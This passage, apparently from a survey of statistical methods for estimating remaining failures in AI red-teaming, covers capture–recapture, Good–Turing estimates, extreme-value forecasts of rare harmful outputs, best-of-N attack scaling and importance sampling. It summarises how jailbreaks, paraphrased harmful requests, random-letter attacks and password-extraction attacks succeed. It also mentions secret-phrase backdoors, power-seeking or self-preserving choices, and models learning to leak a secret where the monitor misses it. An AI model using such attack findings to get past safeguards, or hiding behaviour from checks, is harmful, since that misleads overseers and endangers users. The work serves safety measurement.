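The singletons showed clearly that discovery was slowing, but the estimated total was less reliable. At 12 hours, the estimate implied that about 1,430 paths were still undiscovered, but the fuzzer found only 448 more by the end of the week. At 24 hours, it implied that about 110 were undiscovered, and the fuzzer found about 300 more. The first estimate was well above the final one, even though Chao1 is supposed to be a lower bound. AFL builds on inputs that reach new code, so the chance of finding any given path changes during the run.

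Böhme also ran the fuzzer ten times on each of six programs, for 100 hours each time. Chao1 came within 10% of the reference total in the first 12 hours for four programs, and took 48 hours for the other two. But the reference total was the estimate at 100 hours, so the error had to shrink as the runs approached that point.

Böhme tested forecasts against the number of paths the fuzzer went on to find. From hour 18, forecasts of up to four hours ahead were within 2% of the true count. The count includes paths already found, which makes a small percentage error easier to achieve. For one program, the fuzzer found only 45 of the 2,657 paths between hour 6 and hour 48, so a forecast of no new paths would also have been within 2%.

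The best evidence for the method comes from libxml2, the program on which the fuzzer was furthest from finished. After 100 hours, the fuzzer had found 7,656 paths on average, an estimated 66% of the total, which implies a total of about 11,600. Böhme let these runs continue to 800 hours, and the average rose to 10,846.

The estimates also did better than simpler stopping rules. Many testers look at how long ago they last found something new, but in the libjpeg-turbo run this figure could change by a factor of 10,000 within minutes. AFL has an optional rule that, from the hundredth pass through its stored inputs, ends the run when a full pass finds nothing. On openssl, this rule would have ended the run at about six hours with 1,041 paths found, but the fuzzer found about 400 more by hour 100. Böhme instead suggests treating a run as incomplete if it has found less than 95% of the estimated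 total, and as nearly complete from 98%.

An older objection is that nobody can reason from tested inputs to untested ones. The computer scientist John Rushby argued in 1992 that engineers can test a bridge at a few points because its behaviour changes smoothly between them, but software can behave very differently on two nearly identical inputs. Böhme replies that the species estimates don't assume smoothness. They predict how often random inputs will show something new, not what any particular untested input will do. A programmer could easily write a program with one extremely unlikely branch that no estimator would detect. Böhme answers that typical programs don't have this structure, but a language model trained to misbehave only after a secret phrase would resemble such a program.

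As with the rule of three, the limit covers only failures that the testing tool or judge can recognise.

### Two teams testing the same system

Testers can also estimate what is missing by comparing the findings of two teams. Suppose team A finds 12 distinct failures, team B finds 10, and six are on both lists. Team B has found six of team A's 12, so it seems to find about half of what is there. If its 10 failures are half of the total, the total is 20:

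total ≈ (12 × 10)/6 = 20

Together the teams have found 16, so about four are still undiscovered. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations by marking a first catch and counting the marked animals in a second. *The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015), a column for security professionals, recommends a corrected formula for small samples, which gives an estimated total of 19.4 here.

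Geer wanted to know whether fixing security flaws is worth the effort. Fixing one flaw is a real improvement if a program has six, but makes no measurable difference if it has 6,000. To estimate how many flaws a program has, Geer proposed hiring three or more teams to attack it independently. A company could use this as a stopping rule by testing until the estimated number of failures that every team has missed falls below a limit.

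The calculation assumes that the teams work independently. If both start from the same published list of attacks, they will tend to find the same failures, and the estimate will be too low. With eight shared failures instead of six, the estimated total falls to 15 and only one failure seems to remain unfound. If the teams divide the work between them, they will tend to share fewer failures, and the estimate will be too high. With three shared failures, it rises to 40.

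Teams that never communicate can still produce dependent lists, because some failures are easier to find than others. Suppose a chatbot has 10 easy failures, which each team finds with 80% probability, and 40 hard ones, which each team finds with 10% probability. Each team will find about 12 failures, and the lists will share about seven, nearly all of them easy. This overlap gives an estimated total of about 21, when the true total is 50. Geer repeats advice from a 1993 study at Bell Labs to group flaws by difficulty and make a separate estimate for each group. This works only if more than one reviewer has found some of the flaws in each group.

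Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, measured how badly dependence between logs can distort the estimate. The study used several incomplete logs to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions none of them had recorded, then checked the estimate against a separate ledger that gave the true number. When the estimate included a record of the system's final state, the 95% confidence interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs. With only the two activity logs, the interval contained it in 10 runs, because the same outages had removed entries from both logs.

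In simulations, Theodoro also made the logs lose more of the actions that the final state didn't reveal. Raising that loss by a fifth cut the share of correct intervals from about 95% to 19%, while the intervals became barely wider. An analyst could not have seen the problem in the output, so a company that uses this kind of estimate for red teaming has to check for dependence by looking at how the teams worked. The result also suggests that two teams with different methods, such as human experts and an automated search, are better than two teams of the same kind.

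### From testers to users

A missing mass of 0.8% applies only to the testers' queries, but a developer deciding whether to release a system needs the figure for users. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, apply the same formula to reports from a trial release, treating each report as one user's encounter with a defect. The share of reports that describe a defect nobody else reported then estimates the chance that the next user's encounter involves an undiscovered defect. Because the reports come from users, the developer needs no separate model of how people use the software.

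The data must show how many users encountered each defect. A bug list with one entry per defect would make every defect a singleton and the estimate 100%. After repairing defects, a developer needs new reports to make the estimate again.

The result that Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call an upper bound is one only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects, the mean estimate after 25 reports was 29.3%, and the true missing mass was 27.7%. But the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of individual runs, rising to 57% with 50 reports. A developer who wants 95% confidence would have to add a margin to the estimate.

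A failure that testers have seen once or twice is no longer missing, but they may not know enough about it to fix it. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore extend the missing mass to include every class that has appeared fewer than τ times. In the 1,000-query campaign with τ set at 5, the Good–Turing method gives:

(1 × 8 + 2 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 + 5 × 1)/1,000 = 3.1%

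About half of the failing responses, which make up 6% of the total, should come from failures the testers have seen four times or fewer.

Pal and colleagues applied the idea to training data from wearable motion sensors and hospital records. In both, about 95% of the probability belonged to situations with fewer than five examples. Much of that high percentage comes from the choice of categories. The hospital data covered only 275 admissions, sorted by detailed diagnosis codes, so a diagnosis needed nearly 2% of all admissions to reach five examples. In one set of sensor data, defining situations more finely raised their number from 14 to 78, and the blind-spot mass also rose.

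The missing mass also doesn't show how the remaining risk is divided. A figure of 0.8% could come from one undiscovered failure that affects 1 query in 125, or from 800 failures that each affect 1 in 100,000. Missing the single common failure would be a serious oversight. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) puts an upper limit on the probability of the most common failure that testers haven't yet seen.

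If the testers have a fixed list of M possible failures, a simple version of the limit extends the rule of three:

limit = ln(M/0.05)/n

With one possible failure, the limit is the familiar 3/n. With a list of 100 possible failures and 1,000 queries, it is 0.76%, so the testers can be 95% confident that every listed failure they haven't seen has a probability below 0.76%. To decide when to stop, they choose the probability at which missing a failure would be unacceptable and continue until the limit falls below it. For 0.5% and a list of 100, that takes about 1,520 queries.

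Red teamers usually can't list every possible failure. Colombi and colleagues prove that, if the number of classes is unlimited, no useful limit on what remains unseen can depend on the number of queries alone. Their limits also use the observed counts and require a mild condition on the probabilities. In their tests, stopping rules based on these limits remained reliable when they added false rare classes to the data, like those a judge's false alarms would create. Rules based on estimated completeness sometimes stopped too early or required much more sampling.

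### How far ahead the counts can reach

Forecasts get worse as testers look further ahead. The oldest forecasting formula, which Good and Toulmin published in 1956, uses all the counts and not only the first two. For a second campaign r times as long as the first, it predicts:

new failures ≈ f₁r − f₂r² + f₃r³ − f₄r⁴ + …

Eriksson proves that when the second campaign is no longer than the first (r ≤ 1), no method can have a worst-case error less than about half as large. When r is greater than 1, its powers grow so fast that a few common failures dominate the result. The table shows the results of three formulas for the hypothetical campaign. The third assumes that the probabilities of rare failures follow a power law, in which rarer failures are more numerous.

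| Further queries | Equally likely missing failures | Good–Toulmin | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 | 8 | 6.4 |
| 2,000 | 6.9 | 736 | 11 |
| 9,000 | 8.0 | 397 million | 30 |

The formulas agree for 500 queries. For 1,000, they give between five and eight, a difference smaller than the typical error of the Good–Toulmin forecast, which is about five by Eriksson's error formula. For 2,000, the Good–Toulmin figure is impossibly high, because 2,000 queries should produce only about 120 failing responses.

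Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu showed in 2016 that smoothed versions of the formula can be used to forecast further ahead. They also proved that, without extra assumptions, the distance any method can forecast, as a multiple of the sample size, grows only with the logarithm of the sample size. A campaign of 1,000 queries would have to grow to about a million to double that multiple.

To go further, testers have to assume something about the tail, the failures too rare to have appeared. The last row of the table shows how much the forecast depends on that assumption. Another 9,000 queries will find eight more failures if the missing ones are equally likely, but about 30 if their probabilities follow a power law, and in that case discoveries will continue afterward. The counts in a campaign of 1,000 queries are too small to show which assumption is right.

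Estimates of the missing mass have a similar limit. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas acknowledge earlier work showing that they cannot be consistent without assumptions about the tail. This is compatible with the guarantee of 16 percentage points, which holds for any population and tightens as queries accumulate, because the missing mass also shrinks. The estimate can therefore remain wrong by a large factor even when the error in percentage points is tiny.

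For a popular service, the ratio between two failure rates matters even when both rates are small. Suppose that undiscovered failures affect 1 in 10,000 queries to one chatbot and 1 in a million to another, and that each handles a million queries a day. If the failures are all different, the first chatbot will produce about 100 new kinds of failure a day at the start, and the second about one. Yet a tester could barely tell the two apart with 1,000 more queries.

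### Use in red teaming language models

Very few red-teaming studies of language models use any of these estimators, and most describe only what they found. Wei and colleagues report the number of distinct vulnerabilities found per unit of time, the number of threat categories covered and the novelty of the attacks, but don't estimate what remains. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends counting every test prompt on which at least one variant of an attack succeeds, which is also a count of observed failures.

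In its study of attacks on AI agents, *ASPIRE* (2026) borrows the Gini–Simpson index from ecology to show whether a few kinds of vulnerability dominate the findings. The index gives little weight to the rare categories that singleton-based estimates depend on.

The closest application is VSAT, a 2026 study by Daishiro Hirashima that Theodoro cites. It uses capture–recapture to estimate how complete a security audit is when a language model examines a web application from several angles. The language model in this study is the tester, not the system being tested.

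In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) also applied the method to what language models know. They asked models for lists of mathematical theorems 30,000 times, checked the answers against reference sources, merged different names for the same theorem and counted how often each appeared. ChatGPT-3.5 named 868 theorems and GPT-4o named 702, but the estimated totals were 1,064 and 1,189, which put GPT-4o ahead. A red team could follow the same steps, using a judge instead of reference sources and counting distinct failures instead of theorems. It should be more cautious when estimating the total, since Li and colleagues extrapolated to 100 times their sample, well beyond the range that is safe without assumptions about the tail.

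Researchers rarely publish the counts needed to estimate how many failures remain. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) examined three published classifications of language model errors. They gave final totals, such as 17 categories from more than 10,000 errors, but did not record how the number of categories grew. The paper proposes drawing repeated subsamples of the errors and plotting the number of categories in each. A table of how many failures appeared once, twice and so on would provide the same information.

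The number of failures found only once can help estimate how many new ones another round of testing would find. The security company Snyk (2026) had language models look for vulnerabilities in the same code five times with identical instructions. The models reported 161 distinct problems that were not on Snyk's reference list, and 80 of these appeared in only one of the five rounds. That is an average of 16 per round, so a sixth round should report slightly fewer than 16 new problems. Some of the 80 may be false alarms, in which case the forecast also includes false alarms.

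## The view that rare failures can be forecast from small probabilities

Counts of singletons and doubletons are useful only once a system has failed, and the rule of three uses only the absence of failures. Neither method distinguishes among queries that passed. But a language model can respond differently each time it receives the same query, so a query that passed once may have an elicitation probability of 1 in 500 or 1 in a billion. On this view, testers should measure these small probabilities and use them to forecast failures when the system handles far more queries than any test could contain.

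### What a query that passed can show

Suppose two chatbots each answer the same 1,000 queries without a failure. The rule of three gives both the same upper limit on their failure rate, 0.3%. The tester then repeats every query thousands of times. One query makes the first chatbot fail once in 200 responses, while no query makes the second fail more than once in 10,000. The first chatbot is likely to fail much sooner in use, even though the original results were identical.

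In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent five open models 313 harmful requests, worded plainly and without tricks. For each request, they first took one response built by always choosing the most likely next word, then sampled 10,000 responses.

| Model | Requests with a harmful response: one response each | 10,000 responses each |
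|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe in the first column but not in the second.

Errors by the judge could explain part of the rise. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, false alarms alone would make about 63% of requests seem to produce a harmful response. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that false alarms occur at most a fifth of that rate on that model's responses.

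Such probabilities matter because so many people use these systems. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that behaviour developers never see during testing is likely to become prominent after release.

### Extending a line through the ten highest scores

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how high the highest elicitation probability will be among a large number of queries, using a much smaller test set from the same source. Their method has four steps:

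1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit, so extending a line on this scale never gives a probability above 1.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. For n queries, find the score that one query in n should exceed, ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

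Jones and colleagues expect a straight line because of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent values follow one of three patterns. They assume the Gumbel pattern, under which the points in step 3 lie close to a line once the scores are high enough.

In a test of 1,000 queries, the ten highest scores run from roughly the top 1% to the top 0.1%. Suppose the elicitation probability on the fitted line is 1 in a million at the top 1% and 1 in 10,000 at the top 0.1%. Extending the line gives the last three rows of this table.

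| Number of queries | Score | Forecast of the highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 1 in 464 |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 1 in 15 |

Each tenfold increase in queries adds about 0.41 to the score, which shrinks the exponent by a third, so a probability of 10⁻⁶ becomes 10⁻⁴ and then about 10⁻²·⁷. A developer who saw no failures in this test would learn that a million queries will probably include one that fails about once in 15 responses.

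Jones and colleagues forecast three measures of risk:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, as in the table.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 10%, the line in the example gives about one query in 2.6 million.
- *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when the system responds once to each of n queries, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

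Aggregate risk can be high even when worst-query risk is low. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, no single query is much use to an attacker, but the chance of at least one failure across all of them is 63%.

### How close the forecasts came

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100, 500 or 1,000 queries and compared each forecast with the true maximum among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

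Sampling enough responses to all these queries would have taken too much computation. In most experiments, the researchers therefore used the probability of one specific harmful sentence as the elicitation probability. They could calculate this from the model's word probabilities without generating any responses.

They compared the line with a simpler forecast that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

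| Risk measure | Line through the ten highest scores | Normal distribution fitted to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, all test sizes | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The simpler forecast does worse because ordinary queries, which make up most of the data, determine its shape.

Forecasts of worst-query risk from the line were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the figure was 86%. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

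The direction of the error also matters, because a forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release an unsafe system. Forecasts from the line were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

The probability of one sentence is a poor substitute for the probability of any harmful response, since a model can give the same instructions in many different words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku with 10,000 queries. They sampled at least 100 responses to each query and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The average error in forecasts of worst-query risk was 0.17 orders of magnitude. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%. However, the elicitation probabilities were much larger than in the main experiment, which makes small errors easier to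 achieve. The experiment also required at least a million responses.

The method also applies to harmless queries. In another experiment, the queries were harmless system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, and the failure was choosing a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The line again predicted worst-query risk better than the simpler method, with an average error of 0.06 orders of magnitude compared with 0.12.

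The forecasts can also help a red team choose between attacker models. Suppose it can afford either 50,000 queries written by a cheap model or 5,000 written by a better model that costs ten times as much. The team tries a few hundred queries from each, extends both lines and picks the model with the higher forecast. Jones and colleagues simulated this choice in 223 settings, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the cheap model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the expensive one. The forecast picked the better model 63% of the time, a modest improvement over the 54% achieved by always picking the model that won more often. It was more useful when the choice mattered most, picking correctly 79% of the time when the two outcomes differed by a factor of more than 100.

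A developer could also use these forecasts to decide when to stop testing. The developer would set a limit on aggregate risk over the number of queries it expects, then test until the plausible range of forecasts lies entirely above or below that limit. Extra queries make the forecast more precise but don't make the system safer, so a range above the limit is a reason to stop testing and fix the system. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure after release, when developers can use real queries to estimate how much longer the system is likely to run at low risk.

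### Why repeated attempts follow a power law

Jones and colleagues forecast what happens as the number of different queries grows. An attacker may instead have a fixed list of harmful requests and try each one repeatedly, sampling new responses or randomly changing the wording. The quantity to forecast is then ASR@N, the share of requests that succeed within N attempts.

For a single request with success probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially as N grows. But in earlier experiments, this chance, averaged over many requests, fell much more slowly. It followed a power law, so each tenfold increase in attempts multiplied the average by the same factor.

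*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to how success probabilities vary among requests. For example, half the requests might have a success probability of 1 in 10, a quarter 1 in 100, an eighth 1 in 1,000, and so on.

| Attempts per request | One request at 1%: chance of no success | Mixed requests: share with no success |
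|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 65% |
| 100 | 37% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 16% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 8% |

By 1,000 attempts, nearly all the requests with a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance of success per attempt have succeeded, and the remaining ones are harder. With each tenfold increase in attempts, nearly all of another group succeeds and about half as many requests remain, although the chance that any individual request has not yet succeeded still falls exponentially with the number of attempts.

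Schaeffer and colleagues prove that this connection holds in both directions. If the density of requests with success probability p is proportional to p^(b−1) near p = 0, the average follows a power law with exponent b. Under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b implies that density. The later part of the curve therefore depends almost entirely on the hardest requests.

Their analysis of existing data supports the explanation. On 159 harmful requests, the success rates of attacks on several commercial models had a long tail of very small values and followed a power law on average. Llama 3 8B Instruct was an exception because every request succeeded against it within the sampling budget. It therefore had no tail of very hard requests, and its attack success rate rose faster than any power law. A forecast that assumed a power law would have made this model look safer than it was.

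### Predicting ASR at 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) turn this explanation into a forecasting method called SABER in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They assume that the success probability, p, varies among requests according to a Beta distribution. This distribution covers values between 0 and 1 and can take many shapes, depending on two parameters, α and β. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1).

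To find the share of requests that survive N attempts, they average (1 − p)^N over this distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^N only raises the second exponent from β − 1 to β + N − 1, so the result is a ratio of two Beta functions, B(α, β + N)/B(α, β). For large N, this ratio is close to a constant times N^(−α):

1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−α)

The constant C depends on α and β. The same equation holds for the smaller number of attempts n that the testers have actually made, and dividing one equation by the other removes C:

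ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

Suppose that 40% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.3. For 1,000 attempts, (100/1,000)^0.3 is about 0.5, so half of the remaining 60% should still be unbroken:

ASR@1,000 ≈ 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%

At 10,000 attempts, the forecast is 85%. A larger α means that the success rate rises faster. (Feng and colleagues say the opposite in one passage, but their formula contradicts it.)

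Testers estimate α by choosing the α and β that make the observed number of successes for each request most likely. A request with no successes in 100 attempts still counts as evidence, because the fitted distribution allows for success probabilities so small that 100 attempts would usually all fail.

The baseline in the experiments takes each request's observed success rate as its true probability, so it predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. Feng and colleagues compared SABER with this baseline on 159 requests, using three attack programs, two target models and two judges. When forecasting ASR@1,000 from 100 attempts per request, SABER had an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline.

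SABER's largest error was about six percentage points, when it forecast 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%. Its forecasts were too low in nine of the 12 combinations and too high in two. Most of the errors were small, but a developer who relied on the method would usually have underestimated the risk.

The experiments also show why a single-attempt success rate can mislead. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a program that makes random changes to letters was initially less successful than a trained attack model but overtook it by the 15th attempt. After 1,000 attempts, the program had succeeded on 92.6% of requests and the trained model on 75.2%.

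Testers can also invert the formula to estimate how many attempts they need to reach a chosen success rate. In the example above, reaching 95% takes about 400,000 attempts per request. If α is 0.25 instead of 0.3, the figure rises to about 2.1 million, and if α is 0.35, it falls to about 120,000. A small error in α therefore changes this estimate much more than it changes the forecast for 1,000 attempts, which moves by only three or four percentage points either way.

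A common alternative is to plot ASR@N for the attempts already made and extend the curve as a straight line on logarithmic axes. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, show why this works badly with small budgets. The points on the curve all come from the same responses, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others. The curve may also not follow a power law yet. In their tests, the extended lines often predicted success rates above 100%.

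Like Feng and colleagues, Kazdan and colleagues fit a Beta distribution to the counts, but they also move attempts from easy requests to hard ones. Ten more attempts on a request that succeeds half the time barely affect the long-range forecast, while attempts on a request that has never succeeded help show the shape of the tail.

Both methods use a Beta distribution, which makes the strong assumption that every request has some chance of succeeding. With enough attempts, the forecast therefore always approaches 100%. A hundred failed attempts can't show whether a request's success probability is 1 in 100,000 or zero, so a small test can't determine whether the curve will level off below 100%. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that if the true probabilities don't follow a Beta distribution, their forecast may converge on the wrong value however many samples they take.

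### Measuring probabilities too small to sample

To estimate a probability of 1 in a million to within about 10% by plain sampling, a tester needs about 100 million responses. Importance sampling can reduce this number enormously. The tester samples from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then corrects for the alteration by giving each failing response a weight:

weight = probability of the response under the original model ÷ probability under the altered model

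The estimate is the sum of the weights of the failing responses divided by the total number of responses. Suppose the altered model fails in 500 of 1,000 responses, and each failing response is 5,000 times less likely under the original model. Each failure then has a weight of 1/5,000, the weights add to 0.1, and the estimate is 0.1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered model can produce every failing response that the original can.

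Angell and colleagues used this method on the five models in the first table. It matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They could check the estimates only for failures common enough to appear in 10,000 ordinary responses, so their much smaller estimates, some below 1 in a billion, are less certain.

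In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tested about 300 rarer events, with probabilities as low as 1 in a billion. They chose events whose probabilities they could calculate independently, such as whether a particular word fragment appears in the output. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, their method was on average over 800 times more efficient than plain sampling, even counting the training of the altered model. On the smaller of their two models, 128 responses per estimate were typically enough to come within a factor of about 16 of the true value 95% of the time. Both models were small by current standards, and the appearance of a word is much easier to define than harm.

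They also give a formula that shows when importance sampling works. For N responses, the variance of the estimate, relative to the square of the true probability, is:

[(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]/N

Here r is the share of the altered model's responses that fail. The term χ² measures how unevenly the alteration has raised the probabilities of different failing responses, and is zero if it has multiplied them all by the same factor. With r at 50%, the standard error from 100 responses is 10% of the true value if χ² is zero and about 140% if χ² is 99.

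Testers may not notice a large χ². Suppose a model can fail in two ways, the first accounting for 90% of the failure probability, and the alteration makes only the second common. The tester will see many failures with similar weights and a steady estimate, but that estimate will be about a tenth of the true value until a failure of the first kind happens to appear. Yang and colleagues stress that the observed weights can't prove that the altered model covers every way of failing.

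Importance sampling also requires access to the model's internals, or at least its word probabilities, which outside testers of commercial systems often lack. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only the model's responses. It estimates a small probability as a product of larger ones, which works if the failure has degrees of severity.

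One of their tests estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would write at least 6,000 tokens (word fragments) in response to a random string of text. Their program sent 1,000 such prompts and kept the 100 with the longest responses, which were all at least 492 tokens. It then made small changes to these prompts, keeping only changes that still produced responses above that length, until it had a new set of 1,000. The longest 10% of the new responses had at least 1,022 tokens, and the longest 10% of the next set had at least 2,243. In the last set, about 23% reached 6,000. The estimate is therefore:

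0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.23 = 0.00023, or about 1 in 4,300

This took 3,700 queries. Plain sampling would be expected to find less than one such response in that many. Eshra and colleagues compared the method with plain sampling in four cases and found that the averages agreed within the margin of error, but they didn't check probabilities this small. Very long responses waste money rather than cause injury, and many dangerous failures have no scale of severity as simple as length.

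Better measurements could also improve the forecasts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests using precise estimates of individual elicitation probabilities as inputs to the method of Jones and colleagues.

### What ten points can support

Even with perfect measurements, a line through ten points is uncertain. By a standard approximation, the relative standard error of a slope fitted this way is √(2/k), where k is the number of points, or about 45% for ten. In the 1,000-query example, the forecast for 100,000 queries was 1.7%. If the top of the line stays fixed and the slope changes by one standard error in either direction, the forecast ranges from 0.5% to 12%. Using 50 points would reduce the relative standard error to 20%, but would also include more ordinary queries, which may not lie on the same line.

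*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) divides the forecast's error into parts. One part is chance variation in the highest scores, which pushes the forecast upward on average when it uses ten points. This may explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated risk more often than they underestimated it. Another part arises when the true tail bends away from the line. The forecast can then be too high or too low, and the error depends on the model.

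The third part arises when a rare kind of query is missing from the test. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were attacks far stronger than the rest. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these stronger attacks, and the line then described only the weaker ones. A set of 891 usually contained at least one. No forecasting method can correct for this if the scores on common queries carry no information about the rare ones.

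These errors also appear with real users' prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability of a response beginning with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. Jones and colleagues generated their queries for each substance from a single source, which probably made the tails more regular than the tails for prompts from many people.

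Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the forecast accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, then train the model to reduce the gap between the forecast and the actual highest scores. This cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 in the password experiment and 3.2 on the WildChat prompts, so the typical error on the WildChat prompts fell by a little under half.

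Such training can make a model more predictable by making it less safe. In a version without safeguards, the forecast improved while the highest probability of revealing the password rose from 11% to over 50%. The main version therefore blocks changes that would raise a risk score. A model might also learn to reveal the password later in its response, where the score doesn't detect it. To check for this, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer responses from a model before and after training. The original revealed the password in 388 of them and the retrained model in none.

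### Why the queries need one fixed source

Like the rule of three, all these forecasts apply only to queries from the same source as the test queries. The choice of source can matter more than the number of queries. Eshra and colleagues generated their random prompts using a second language model, and replacing that model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. They therefore present their figures as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as failure rates in actual use.

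Even ordinary rewording can greatly change the probability of a harmful response. Angell and colleagues had a language model paraphrase each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to make the requests more effective. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful response rose from about 1 in 8 million for the original to 28% for the most harmful paraphrase. A tester who measured only the original would have concluded that the request almost never produced a harmful response.

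Measuring many wordings of a request helps forecast rare failures. Angell and colleagues used a random 30% of their paraphrases to forecast the highest risk in the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. But this was an easy test, because the second group was little more than twice as large as the first and contained rewordings of the same requests.

The assumption does not hold for an attacker who learns from each response. Jones and colleagues consider only attackers who don't adapt, and Kazdan and colleagues exclude methods that use earlier attempts to improve later ones. Feng and colleagues treat α and β as properties of one set of requests tested under one combination of attack program, target model and judge. A developer who changes any of these has to estimate α and β again.

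## The view that safety should be stated as the effort needed to cause a failure

Testers can measure how long it takes attackers who learn from each response to succeed, even when forecasts don't cover such attackers. Supporters of this approach would ask how long a capable attacker would need to find a failure instead of how many failures remain.

One argument for this view is that almost any AI system fails if people try hard enough to break it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) summarizes two years of government testing. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested, meaning a way past the safeguards that works on a wide range of harmful requests. Finding one took them from minutes to many hours.

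### What a success rate leaves out

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, imagine asking two models for a defamatory article. One complies on the first attempt and the other on the tenth. With ten attempts allowed, the attack success rate is 100% for both, although the second model took ten times the effort. Computer security has long rated systems by their "work factor", the computation an attacker needs to break them. Ehghaghi and colleagues want to rate language models in the same way, and argue that developers should aim to make attacks require more effort than realistic attackers can manage, rather than make them impossible.

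The effort needed to cause a failure depends on the method of attack. One study measured how much computation each attack needed to succeed on half of 200 harmful requests. An attack that uses the model's internals needed twenty times as much computation against a model with 7 billion parameters as against a similar one with 0.5 billion. For an attack that uses stock prompts, the increase was only 2.8 times, and this attack needed less computation than the other against both models. An attacker would choose the method that needs less computation, so the smaller increase matters more. Part of that increase doesn't reflect greater resistance, because a larger model uses more computation for every response.

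Two other papers address the same problem. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a success rate that gives less weight to successes that took more steps. *MT-JailBench* (2026) recommends that researchers report and control their budgets.

### Time to first failure

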